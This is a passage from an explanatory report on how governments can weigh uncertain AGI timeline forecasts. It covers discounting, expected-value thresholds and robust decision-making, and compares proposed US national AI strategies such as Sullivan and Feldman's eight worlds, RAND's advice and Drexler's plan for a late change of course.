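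The record supports a narrower correction. The tournament's forecasters failed to beat simple extrapolation, so anyone who predicts coding or mathematics scores well below the recent trend should name what will hold them down, such as a shortage of chips or a test with faulty answers. A benchmark's difficulty has been a poor reason so far. Anyone who predicts scores well above the trend should likewise name a cause. This rule doesn't settle how many years of data to fit the trend to, which is where Todd and Cotra went wrong.

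## How much weight a plan should give an uncertain forecast

After correcting a forecast for past errors, a planner still has to decide how far to act on it. Given a 40% chance of some AI capability by 2030, they might plan as if the chance were 40%, 20% or zero. Discounting a forecast means giving it less weight in a decision than its stated probability implies. (Economists also use the word to mean valuing future benefits less than present ones, but that is not the sense used here.) A discount needs a reason, and different reasons call for different corrections, sometimes upwards.

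### Reasons to discount a forecast

Planners most often discount a forecast because they distrust its source. If events that a forecaster put at 20% have happened 35% of the time, the next 20% should count as about 35%. Forecasts of AI capabilities have recently needed an upward correction too, because most forecasts of test scores were too low. But bias differs between groups and changes over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. A correction based on everyone's first-year errors would probably have been too large for the researchers' second-year forecasts.

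A forecast can also get test scores right but misjudge how useful AI will be in real work. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, counts the gap between clean test problems and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. Uncertainty about the gap is a reason to lower the estimated chance that AI will change an economy or a war, but not the forecast of test scores.

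Advanced AI may also become useful too late to affect a particular plan. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a superintelligent system fresh from training might resemble a brilliant graduate who still has to start in an entry-level job. Ord thinks it could take from six months to 20 years to reach senior competence, depending on the job. A five-year delay could make AI irrelevant to a plan that ends in 2030 but would hardly matter to a shipbuilding programme that runs until 2055.

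The last common reason is that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet. A forecast that averages over those choices can mislead the people who will make them. Suppose that a law would cut the chance of an AI disaster from 40% to 10%, and that parliament has an 80% chance of passing it. The overall chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. A member of parliament might read "16%" and decide that the law is hardly needed, but the figure is that low only because the law will probably pass. The right comparison for that vote is between 40% without the law and 10% with it. Convergence Analysis, a research group, points out in an essay on scenario planning that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given.

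Planners can also easily apply the same doubt twice. Suppose a forecaster has already allowed for slow adoption in giving a 30% chance that AI will transform the economy by 2035. A planner who halves that figure because firms adopt technology slowly gets 15% without any new information. Planners can avoid most such mistakes by writing down what a forecast already covers before they adjust it.

### From AI progress to strategic effects

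The doubts about power and timing can be combined in a chain of conditional probabilities. Suppose a defence ministry wants to know the chance that, within the ten years its plan covers, AI progress will produce strategically important systems, meaning ones that change what one state can do to another.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid AI progress continues | 0.7 | 70% |
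| If so, it yields strategically important systems | 0.5 | 35% |
| If so, it does so within the plan's period | 0.6 | 21% |

The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Raising each one by 0.1 gives a final figure of 34%, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 12%.

Multiplying is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often estimate the steps separately, which gives the wrong answer because the steps share causes. Suppose the 70% consists of a 20% chance that progress speeds up sharply and a 50% chance that it keeps its recent pace. After a sharp speed-up, the ministry estimates an 80% chance of strategically important systems and a 90% chance that they come in time. At the recent pace, it estimates 38% and 48%. Averaged over both cases, these are still the 50% and 60% in the table. But the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5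 × 0.38 × 0.48, or 23.5%, rather than the 21% from multiplying the table's figures, because a sharp speed-up makes AI more likely both to become important and to come in time.

Other connections are harder to quantify. Useful systems earn money that pays for more computing power, so success at the second step makes the first more likely to last. Rapid progress might also frighten governments into restricting AI, which would make the later steps less likely.

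The chain also leaves out the possibility that armies turn existing systems into something important even if progress stalls. A 10% chance of that in the 30% of futures where progress stalls would add three percentage points to the probability of the same result.

### The probability at which preparation pays

Whether 21% is high enough to act on depends on what acting costs. Suppose an event with probability p would cause a loss L, and a preparation costing C would prevent a share r of that loss. On average the preparation saves p × r × L, so it pays when

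p > C / (r × L)

If the loss is 100, in any unit, and each preparation prevents 30% of it, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost | Pays above | Average net gain at 40% | Average net gain at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 17% | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 30% | 3 | −3 |

Halving the forecast from 40% to 20% changes only the decision about the most expensive measure. Ministers can therefore decide whether to buy the other two without first agreeing on which figure is right.

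The share of the loss prevented matters as much as the forecast. If these preparations prevent only 10% of the loss, all three thresholds triple, to 20%, 50% and 90%. RAND's review gives a similar reason why officials have made little use of forecasts. Officials who know that an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether anything they do would change it. The review recommends asking forecasters how the probability would change under different policies.

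Some measures are useful even if the event never happens. Suppose the measure that costs 9 also stops ordinary cyberattacks, and that this benefit is worth 4 whether or not the event happens. Its net cost is then 5, so the probability needed to justify it falls from 30% to 17%, and a forecast of 20% would be enough.

### Waiting for better evidence

The threshold rule compares acting now with never acting, but governments can often wait. Suppose that starting the measure costing 9 a year late would prevent a loss of 20 instead of 30. In return, the government would know by then whether the event was coming, and could save its money if it was not. Waiting is better if

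(1 − p) × C > p × (loss that only an early start prevents)

At a probability of 40%, the left side is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and the right side is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The government should therefore wait, although acting at once would also have a net benefit. If the measure cost 2, the left side would be 1.2, and the government should start now.

The government could also do only the slow parts early. Suppose spending 2 now on designs, permits and staff lets it finish the job for 7 next year with no loss of protection. The table gives the average net gain from each approach. The reliable warning is always right. The unreliable one misses half of real events and gives a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where nothing is coming.

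| Approach | Reliable warning, p = 20% | Reliable warning, p = 40% | Unreliable warning, p = 20% | Unreliable warning, p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | −3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Wait a year, then build if warned | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Prepare now, finish if warned | 2.6 | 7.2 | −0.3 | 2.2 |

Staging the commitment is best if the warning is reliable. If it is unreliable, the government should wait if the probability is 20% and build everything now if it is 40%. A staged plan therefore depends on how reliable its signposts are, meaning the observable events that a government agrees in advance will make it change the plan. The warning must also come early enough, since two years' notice doesn't help with a power line that takes six years to build.

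In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that uncertainty about AI timelines probably won't resolve until the events arrive, when only the bluntest responses will be left. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should start building earthworks in case it comes later.

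Long projects lose less value than people tend to assume. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value, even if transformative AI would make it worthless. If the chance were one in two, as someone persuaded by the more recent forecasts might think, the project would keep 50% and still be better than a quick one worth a third as much.

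*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives searching for new drugs by hand as an example of work that can safely wait, since AI that is good at drug discovery would soon overtake it. Treaties and institutions need an earlier start because they take years to negotiate, even with excellent AI advice. Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of gaining complete dominance through AI might gladly accept a guaranteed 20% share of power instead, but it would have no reason to share once it had won.

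### Choosing signposts

RAND's review suggests two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes a similar threshold, treating the automation of 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour as the start of an intelligence explosion. Agreeing on this threshold beforehand would help because each step in AI progress may look too small on its own to justify a response.

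Both of RAND's triggers need more detail. With a time horizon of about 40 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach three-week projects in about May 2027 at a 50% success rate, but much later at 80%. The share of research that AI has automated is even harder to define. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August, for instance, counts work that Claude led, which is not the same as work that it automated. A government that hasn't settled these definitions beforehand will argue about them when a trigger seems to have been met.

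RAND's review also warns against tying automatic responses to indicators. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. This advice is in tension with the call for explicit triggers, but a government can follow both if reaching a trigger requires it to hold a review by a set date and leaves the response open.

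### Plans that work across many futures

All the calculations so far need a probability, but AI experts disagree too much to supply one that everyone accepts. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe robust decision-making, which looks for plans that do acceptably across many futures instead of the best plan for the most likely one. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how likely future events are or how actions lead to consequences.

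Planners usually make a prediction and then choose the best response to it. Lempert and colleagues say this works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people argue about the prediction instead of the plan, or choose a plan that fails when the prediction turns out wrong. In robust decision-making, planners start with a plan and search for the conditions that would make it fail.

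They used it on a Southern California water agency's 2005 plan, which had ignored climate change. The team simulated the plan in 200 futures with different climates, costs and rates of water recycling. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. Most of these failures resulted from a combination of at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of the rain reaching underground reserves, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

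The team then left the agency's first steps unchanged but had it compare supply with demand every five years and respond if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the number of high-cost futures from about 120 to about 30. Adding some early improvements to recycling and storage brought the number down to 25. This result is useful for AI policy because most of the gain came from being ready to change course, which didn't require the agency to forecast the climate first.

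A second case shows how one hidden assumption can determine a forecast. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND ran a model thousands of times with different values for 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to cover. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would cover none of those losses, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption about that share led to the opposite conclusion.

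### Robustness and expected value

A simplified AI example shows how robust choices can differ from those that do best on average. The costs in it are invented.

| Plan | AI stalls | AI keeps its recent pace | AI speeds up sharply | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore AI | 0 | 30 | 100 | 65 |
| Hedge | 8 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 20 | 35 | 40 |

Regret is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. For example, if AI speeds up sharply, hedging costs 50 and the crash programme costs 35, so hedging has a regret of 15. One robust rule, min-max regret, picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is hedging. Another, max-min, picks the plan with the best worst case. Here that is the crash programme, which costs at most 40 but costs that much even if AI stalls. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*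 (2025), a paper about climate economics, notes that max-min choices are often too conservative.

If the chances of the three futures are 50%, 30% and 20%, hedging also has the lowest expected cost. The same is true at 30%, 40% and 30%, so advisers who disagree about those chances can still agree on the plan. At 80%, 15% and 5%, ignoring AI has a slightly lower expected cost than hedging, 9.5 against 11.2. At 10%, 30% and 60%, the crash programme has the lowest, 31 against 35.3 for hedging. Hedging does almost as well as the best option in both cases.

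Robust decision-making is most useful in situations like this one, where the disputed probabilities would change the best plan, mistakes are hard to undo and at least one plan does tolerably well in every scenario. Expected value is the better guide when the probabilities are well founded, or when a government makes many small, separate decisions whose errors average out. A robust plan can involve faster action rather than caution or delay. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found that climate policies chosen to hold up under many different models cut emissions faster.

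Philosophers have questioned whether the method avoids probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, point out that a measure of robustness looks a lot like a probability. Counting the futures in which a plan fails gives each one equal weight. If the water team had added 100 more dry futures, the 2005 plan would have looked worse without any new evidence about the climate. Mogensen and Thorstad think the method's defenders may be able to answer this objection. They also ask why anyone should settle for a plan that is good enough, and suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which voters support every candidate they find acceptable. Each future is like a voter who approves every plan that does well enough in it.

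For AI, a bigger obstacle is the lack of a good simulation model. The water team could simulate rainfall and demand, but RAND's review finds no validated model of how technical capability leads to changes in society. The number of possible futures also grows very quickly as uncertain factors are added. In one study that Convergence Analysis describes, five factors gave 486 combinations, and in another, 14 gave more than 15 million. The second study used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so its results still depend on how good those forecasts are.

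### RAND's advice to strategists

RAND's review gives the most detailed advice on using AGI forecasts in policy. Language models drafted most of its text, and a human team directed, checked and revised it. The review rates trends in computing power and investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, as fairly robust signals. It gives low ratings to specific dates and to forecasts of economic effects.

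The main advice is to treat AGI forecasts as defence planners treat possible wars. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter enormously, and they don't wait for agreement on how likely it is. RAND recommends starting with investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. The timing of other policies depends on the area:

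| Policy area | When to act |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI first shows a dangerous ability, even before release |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecast |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs appear, using programmes built in advance |

For security, RAND says governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. This applies the threshold rule with a small cost (C) and a large loss (L), and the argument is convincing for measures as cheap as testing.

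The advice is less helpful once the cheap measures are in place. A government that acts "continuously" still has to decide how much to spend, and it has to judge how likely rapid AI progress is before funding an expensive measure that would be worthwhile only in that case. RAND also concedes that many of its proposals would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, which came seven months later, makes that concession more important.

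### Ord's list of errors

Ord's interview with Wiblin includes a list of 14 mistakes people make about AI timelines. These mistakes affect different stages of the reasoning from a forecast to a plan.

| Stage | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Estimating the pace of progress | Assuming that AI research is just hill-climbing (making small improvements to existing methods); assuming that it is just programming; expecting inputs to keep growing at the same rate; extrapolating a trend with no clear finish line |
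| Judging what AI can do | Believing the current benchmark is the last one; confusing intelligence with capability; assuming that abilities arrive together; trusting how impressive a model seems |
| Reading forecasts | Predicting what could happen instead of what will; using single dates without their error bars; dismissing dissenting experts; using the same words for different events |
| Making decisions | Taking uncertainty as a reason to change nothing; picking the plan with the least regret instead of the one that would do the most good |

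Most of the mistakes in the first two rows make powerful AI seem closer than it is. For example, reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check. Ord says that an AI learning to run a café that way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred.

The forecasts that proved too slow were mainly about test scores, whereas Ord is talking about AI that could take over the world, so their record conflicts with his view less than it seems to. Ord gave the interview in July 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Both developments weaken the case that small improvements to existing methods can't take AI much further, though neither is much evidence about the café.

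Ord doesn't think long timelines are a reason to relax. He thinks governments give far too little attention to the chance that AGI comes soon, while some people who work on AI risk bet too heavily on it.

Ord's warning about regret is mostly about a feeling rather than robust decision-making. People avoid long projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first and made the work pointless. The min-max rule also counts the regret of having built nothing if AI arrives late. Ord's view and robust decision-making do conflict when the probabilities are well founded. At 80%, 15% and 5% in the earlier example, minimising the largest regret means hedging, which does 1.7 worse on average than ignoring AI.

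### Small probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold rule can lead to absurd conclusions. As the possible loss grows, the probability needed to justify a measure falls towards zero. If the loss were a million instead of 100, the measure costing 9 would be worth taking at a probability of 0.003%. Anyone who could describe a big enough catastrophe could then justify almost any spending, however weak the evidence.

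RAND's review objects to the argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because too little preparation is worse than too much. It adds that the downsides of excessive precaution are easy to overlook. Rules written too early can favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never attempted.

One reply is that the probabilities in serious AI forecasts are not tiny. Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%. Ord points out that even a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Governments routinely prepare for floods and nuclear accidents that are less likely than that. But this reply depends on the forecasts being reliable, and estimates of extinction risk can change enormously with the wording of the question. Multiplying such an estimate by a huge loss would produce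 a figure that looks precise but has almost no evidence behind it.

The size of the loss also matters less when a government compares measures against the same catastrophe. If one measure cuts the risk by a percentage point and another, at the same cost, cuts it by a tenth of a point, the first is ten times as effective however large the loss is. A fixed budget then limits total spending, but setting that budget is difficult because the government must again decide how much weight to give the size of the loss.

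A stronger objection to unlimited spending is that a measure may make things worse. A crash programme to build powerful AI before a rival does might prevent a disaster, but it might also cause one by speeding up a race. Suppose the programme has a 51% chance of reducing the loss by 30% and a 49% chance of increasing it by 30%. On average it prevents only 0.6% of the loss. If the loss is 100, spending 9 on the programme isn't justified even if the disaster were otherwise certain.

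On paper, a large enough loss would still outweigh even this doubt, so a government that uses the threshold rule also needs a minimum probability below which it will not act. This minimum will sometimes lead the government to ignore a real danger, but it can be set low without affecting the main decisions about AI. A minimum of 1% would not change the threshold for any measure in the first cost table, because even the cheapest is worth its cost only when the probability is above 7%.

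## National strategies proposed for an uncertain AI future

Since 2025, former officials and researchers, most of them American, have proposed strategies for a government that doesn't know how far or how fast AI will develop. Their proposals differ most on whether a country leading in AI could keep its lead and how much that lead would be worth.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article from January, offer a planning method instead of a forecast. Sullivan was US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman built AI systems for the US government before studying law. They think that confident advice about AI policy depends on hidden answers to three questions:

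1. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged"? By superintelligence they mean AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. Bounded progress hits limits, at least for a while. Jagged progress is uneven, for example strong in mathematics but weak in judgement.
2. Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Rivals might steal a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), train a cheaper model to imitate it, or find ways to train on older chips. But the best AI may also depend on hardware, data and skilled staff that are much harder to reproduce.
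3. Is China racing to build the most capable AI, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances?

With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and secure it, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a lone lead responsibly and earn other countries' trust |
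| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstand AI-enabled attacks while staying at the frontier |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to build up defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and industry, and spread American systems early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and safety |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
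| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default, as in the contest over 5G |

The prospects for limiting AI development differ from world to world. In World One, the United States and China might agree to limit development until their safety systems caught up, but each would gain so much by cheating that the deal would be fragile. A deal is somewhat more plausible in World Three, where both would fear the technology reaching terrorists and rogue states. In World Two, the United States could slow down on its own because no rival would be close.

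Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each major policy makes sense there. Policymakers should then look for ways to limit the damage in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones. Finally, they should hedge by working out which policies help in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case is wrong. The National Security Council would run these tests, and the government would keep a plan ready for each world. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds had changed.

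The first question leaves out the case that best fits the evidence from 2026, in which progress is jagged but not yet bounded. OpenAI's agents did far better on some kinds of research task than on others, while METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Sullivan and Feldman accept that each question has a range of answers, but a planner who sees AI fail at ordinary office work could still wrongly conclude that it is near its limits.

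### Testing policies in all eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman list strengths that most of the worlds would require, including computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research and allies. The value of more specific policies varies from world to world. The table below compares three: export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips, guarding AI companies' model weights, and protecting critical networks such as power grids and hospitals. They explicitly judge export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing. The other ratings are inferences, mostly from Sullivan and Feldman's descriptions of each world.

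| World | Chip export controls | Guarding model weights | Protecting critical networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Essential | Essential | Useful |
| Two | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Three | Useful if China still needs foreign chips | Buys some time | Essential |
| Four | Useful if China still needs foreign chips | Buys some time | Essential |
| Five | Useful | Useful | Useful |
| Six | Slightly useful | Useful | Useful |
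| Seven | Little use, possibly harmful | Little use | Useful |
| Eight | Little use, possibly harmful | Little use | Useful |

Protecting critical networks is worthwhile in all eight worlds, because criminals and hostile states can attack them with AI well short of superintelligence. A government can therefore start this work without answering any of the three questions.

The value of export controls on chips depends mainly on how hard it is to copy breakthroughs. Ministers who disagree about superintelligence could still agree on these controls if they agree on how hard copying is. In World Seven, the controls could do harm because China would get around them by imitating American advances, and the controls would make it harder to sell American systems abroad.

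In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of AI computing power) and China had 15%, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*. If quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, as one model of AI agreements assumes, this fivefold advantage would make American progress about 2.2 times as fast as China's. Cheap copying could cancel much of that large lead in making discoveries.

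Export controls are also harder to reverse than they look. A government can lift them in a day, but by then Chinese firms may have spent years developing their own chips. Delaying tighter controls also has lasting effects, because a government can't take back chips it has already let companies sell. A planner therefore has to judge whether controls that are too strict or too loose would do more harm.

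### Preparing for the worst and holding a lead

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND don't pick one future as the most likely. They point out that events have upset one president's plans after another. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, revolutions in the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult forms they might take.

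Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, possibly within this decade. As a kind of insurance, leaders should work out the difficult trade-offs now and look for practical steps that reduce risk and make the country more competitive, whether they are optimistic or sceptical about the technology.

The examples were chosen with hindsight and leave out foreseeable crises that never happened, which would also have cost money to prepare for. The argument is convincing for exercises, written plans and staff training, which are cheap, but less so for a measure that costs tens of billions of dollars.

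*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives an example of a decision that can't wait for better evidence. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, reaching the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy is planning twelve Columbia-class submarines, which have to stay hidden for decades. Before the last one is first deployed, sensing science would be 50 years ahead of where it was once expected to be when that submarine retired. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. But the Navy has to choose the submarines' design long before it can find out whether the assumption is right.

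The historian Hal Brands, who edited the essay collection *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), goes further, writing that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", in a passage quoted in Amer Alnajar's review. Another contributor, Mark Leonard, predicts that AI will become a commodity and that whoever moves first will lose the advantage. In Sullivan and Feldman's terms, Brands's argument depends on AI being hard to copy, while Leonard expects copying to be easy. Alnajar notes that Brands writes in his conclusion that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but applies this only to America's rivals.

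Even a lasting lead in AI might not bring dominance. RAND's chapter *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that leading powers still depend on other countries' resources and that AI is difficult to adopt. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that AGI would make a country richer or stronger only if it could do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

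### Putting adoption and institutions first

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, think superintelligence is probably not imminent and that AI may keep improving step by step, as other general-purpose technologies have. They compare AI to electricity. The battery dates from 1799 and alternating current from the late 1880s, yet power outlets took many more years to reach most homes. The country that invents a technology also doesn't always gain the most from it. A German engineer built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market, thanks to better production methods.

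They therefore want Washington to concentrate on using AI widely, by training public employees, modernising government data systems and spending billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. They cite surveys in which 88% of companies' AI pilots never reach production. If that figure is right, raising the share that reach production from 12% to 24% would double the number of working systems without any improvement in the models.

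Their technical argument is much weaker now than when they made it. In September 2025 they wrote that the most advanced language models still suffered from shallow reasoning and poor generalisation, and a year later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Their argument about adoption has held up better, since there is still little sign of AI in productivity statistics. They also support research funding and new power supplies, which would help the United States even if AGI came soon.

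Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, although they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat today's institutions as fixed. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up the search for new drugs but clinical trials would still take years. They would treat that as a reason to look for safe ways to speed up drug testing, for instance with more computer simulation.

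They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, governments can't rely mainly on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands and need a society that can withstand misuse. In terms of Sullivan and Feldman's grid, the plan assumes that AI is easy to copy, and resilience is most valuable in Worlds Three and Four. The plan is weaker if AI removes the bottlenecks faster than institutions can reform, or if one country gains a lead that nobody can copy.

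People with opposite forecasts can agree on many measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor also co-wrote, lists several, including independent audits, more transparency from developers, government capacity to track AI, and a ban on letting AI control critical systems on its own. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together members of Congress and outside experts to discuss "no regrets" actions against misuse and loss of control. Participants broadly agreed that the risks could be serious even though timelines are uncertain and AGI has no settled definition.

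### Restraint and a late change of course

Two other proposals aim to make the AI race less dangerous. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, argues for restraint. In American foreign policy, restraint means avoiding unnecessary wars and binding alliances because geography and nuclear weapons already keep the country safe. Lonergan and Jensen expect AI to change economic power more than other kinds of power, and they think several countries will have strong AI in the coming decades. In their view, a Chinese lead would matter only if it threatened the security of the United States.

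Lonergan and Jensen would invest in data centres, cheap energy and supply chains at home, with fairly light regulation. Abroad, they would replace some military alliances with looser partnerships between states, companies and investment funds. They would rely less on punitive trade measures, partly because China can retaliate. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of rare earth minerals, materials that AI hardware needs. They hope that drones and AI could eventually allow a smaller military and a lower defence budget.

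The economic gains may be smaller than they suggest. They cite a JPMorgan report that AI investment added 1.1 percentage points to US growth in the first half of 2025, but Furman's later estimate for data-centre building is much lower, at about 0.3% of GDP so far. The bigger risk is that AI could make submarines easy to find, which would weaken the nuclear deterrence that helps make restraint an acceptable risk.

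Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposes keeping present policies for now while preparing to replace them. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning, because it doesn't know what AI will soon be able to do, what its rivals have or how AI would perform in war. Gaining that confidence could be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed rival that thought it was about to lose for good might attack first.

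Jacquelyn Schneider's chapter in Brands's book gives some reason to doubt the last step. According to Alnajar, Schneider draws on experiments and wargames to find that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to make states strike first. If so, the side that thinks it is ahead may be the greater danger. That would still support Drexler's advice not to bet on winning, but for a different reason.

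In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes an alternative strategy because he expects advanced AI to eventually let countries design and produce complex systems very quickly, including defensive weapons and ways to check what rivals have deployed. Secure software should come first, then verification that doesn't reveal military secrets, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally defences on a huge scale. AI's recent progress in coding and mathematical proof fits the first step. The later steps depend on factories and governments, where progress has been much slower.

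Until then, Drexler wants researchers to study these defences, analyse how national interests might change, and discuss the options with influential analysts in rival countries. Governments would then have workable plans when the dangers forced them to reconsider. This preparation requires few resources, but the change of course could come too late. In the model of AI agreements mentioned earlier, negotiators who wait too long have only about three months left. Drexler thinks the technical change could take months in a fast scenario, and a treaty might take longer.

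### How the strategies compare

| Strategy | If AI progress continues | If it slows | What it loses if its assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman: choose a base case and hedge | Switches to the plans for Worlds One to Four | Switches to the plans for Worlds Five to Eight | Time, if agencies miss the change or react slowly |
| Chorev and Predd: prepare for the worst | Has plans and trained staff ready | Keeps plans it may never use | Money and attention spent on crises that don't come |
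| Brands: keep the United States ahead | Keeps spending to hold the lead | Has a lead that is worth less | Much of the cost of the race, if rivals can copy cheaply |
| Horowitz and Kahn: spread practical AI | Uses AI well, but may be unready for a sudden jump | Gains the most | A decisive lead, if one was available |
| Kapoor and colleagues: reform institutions and build resilience | Absorbs shocks better | Still benefits from the reforms | Protection, if AI changes society faster than institutions can adapt |
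| Lonergan and Jensen: restraint | Builds AI at home and accepts a strong China | Saves on defence | Security, if AI weakens nuclear deterrence |
| Drexler: prepare a late change of course | Moves to shared, verified defences | Continues present policy | The chance to cooperate, if rivals refuse or the change comes too late |

A government could follow several of these strategies at once, for example by preparing networks for AI-enabled attacks while talking to Chinese analysts about verification. The strategies conflict mostly over budgets and policy toward China. For instance, a government can't use chip controls to keep China as far behind as possible and also follow Lonergan and Jensen's advice to avoid punitive economic measures.

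### Objections to planning with worlds

Sullivan and Feldman lay out eight possible worlds in a grid, which makes the worlds look equally likely. They tell policymakers to estimate the odds, but they give no estimates of their own and don't say which world is their base case.

The base case may also be much less likely than the term implies. If a planner puts the chance of superintelligence, hard copying and a racing China at 60% each, and the three are independent, World One is the most likely world, but its probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 22%. The base case would be wrong nearly four times out of five, so the hedge would matter more than the plan for the base case.

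The answers also depend on each other, since China has more reason to race if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. Suppose China has an 85% chance of racing in that situation and a 46% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of racing is still about 60%, but the probability of World One rises to 31%, an increase that anyone who fills in the grid one question at a time will miss.

Another objection is that governments seldom change course because of a signal. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed said it is hard to move large organisations and persuade leaders. One told them, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

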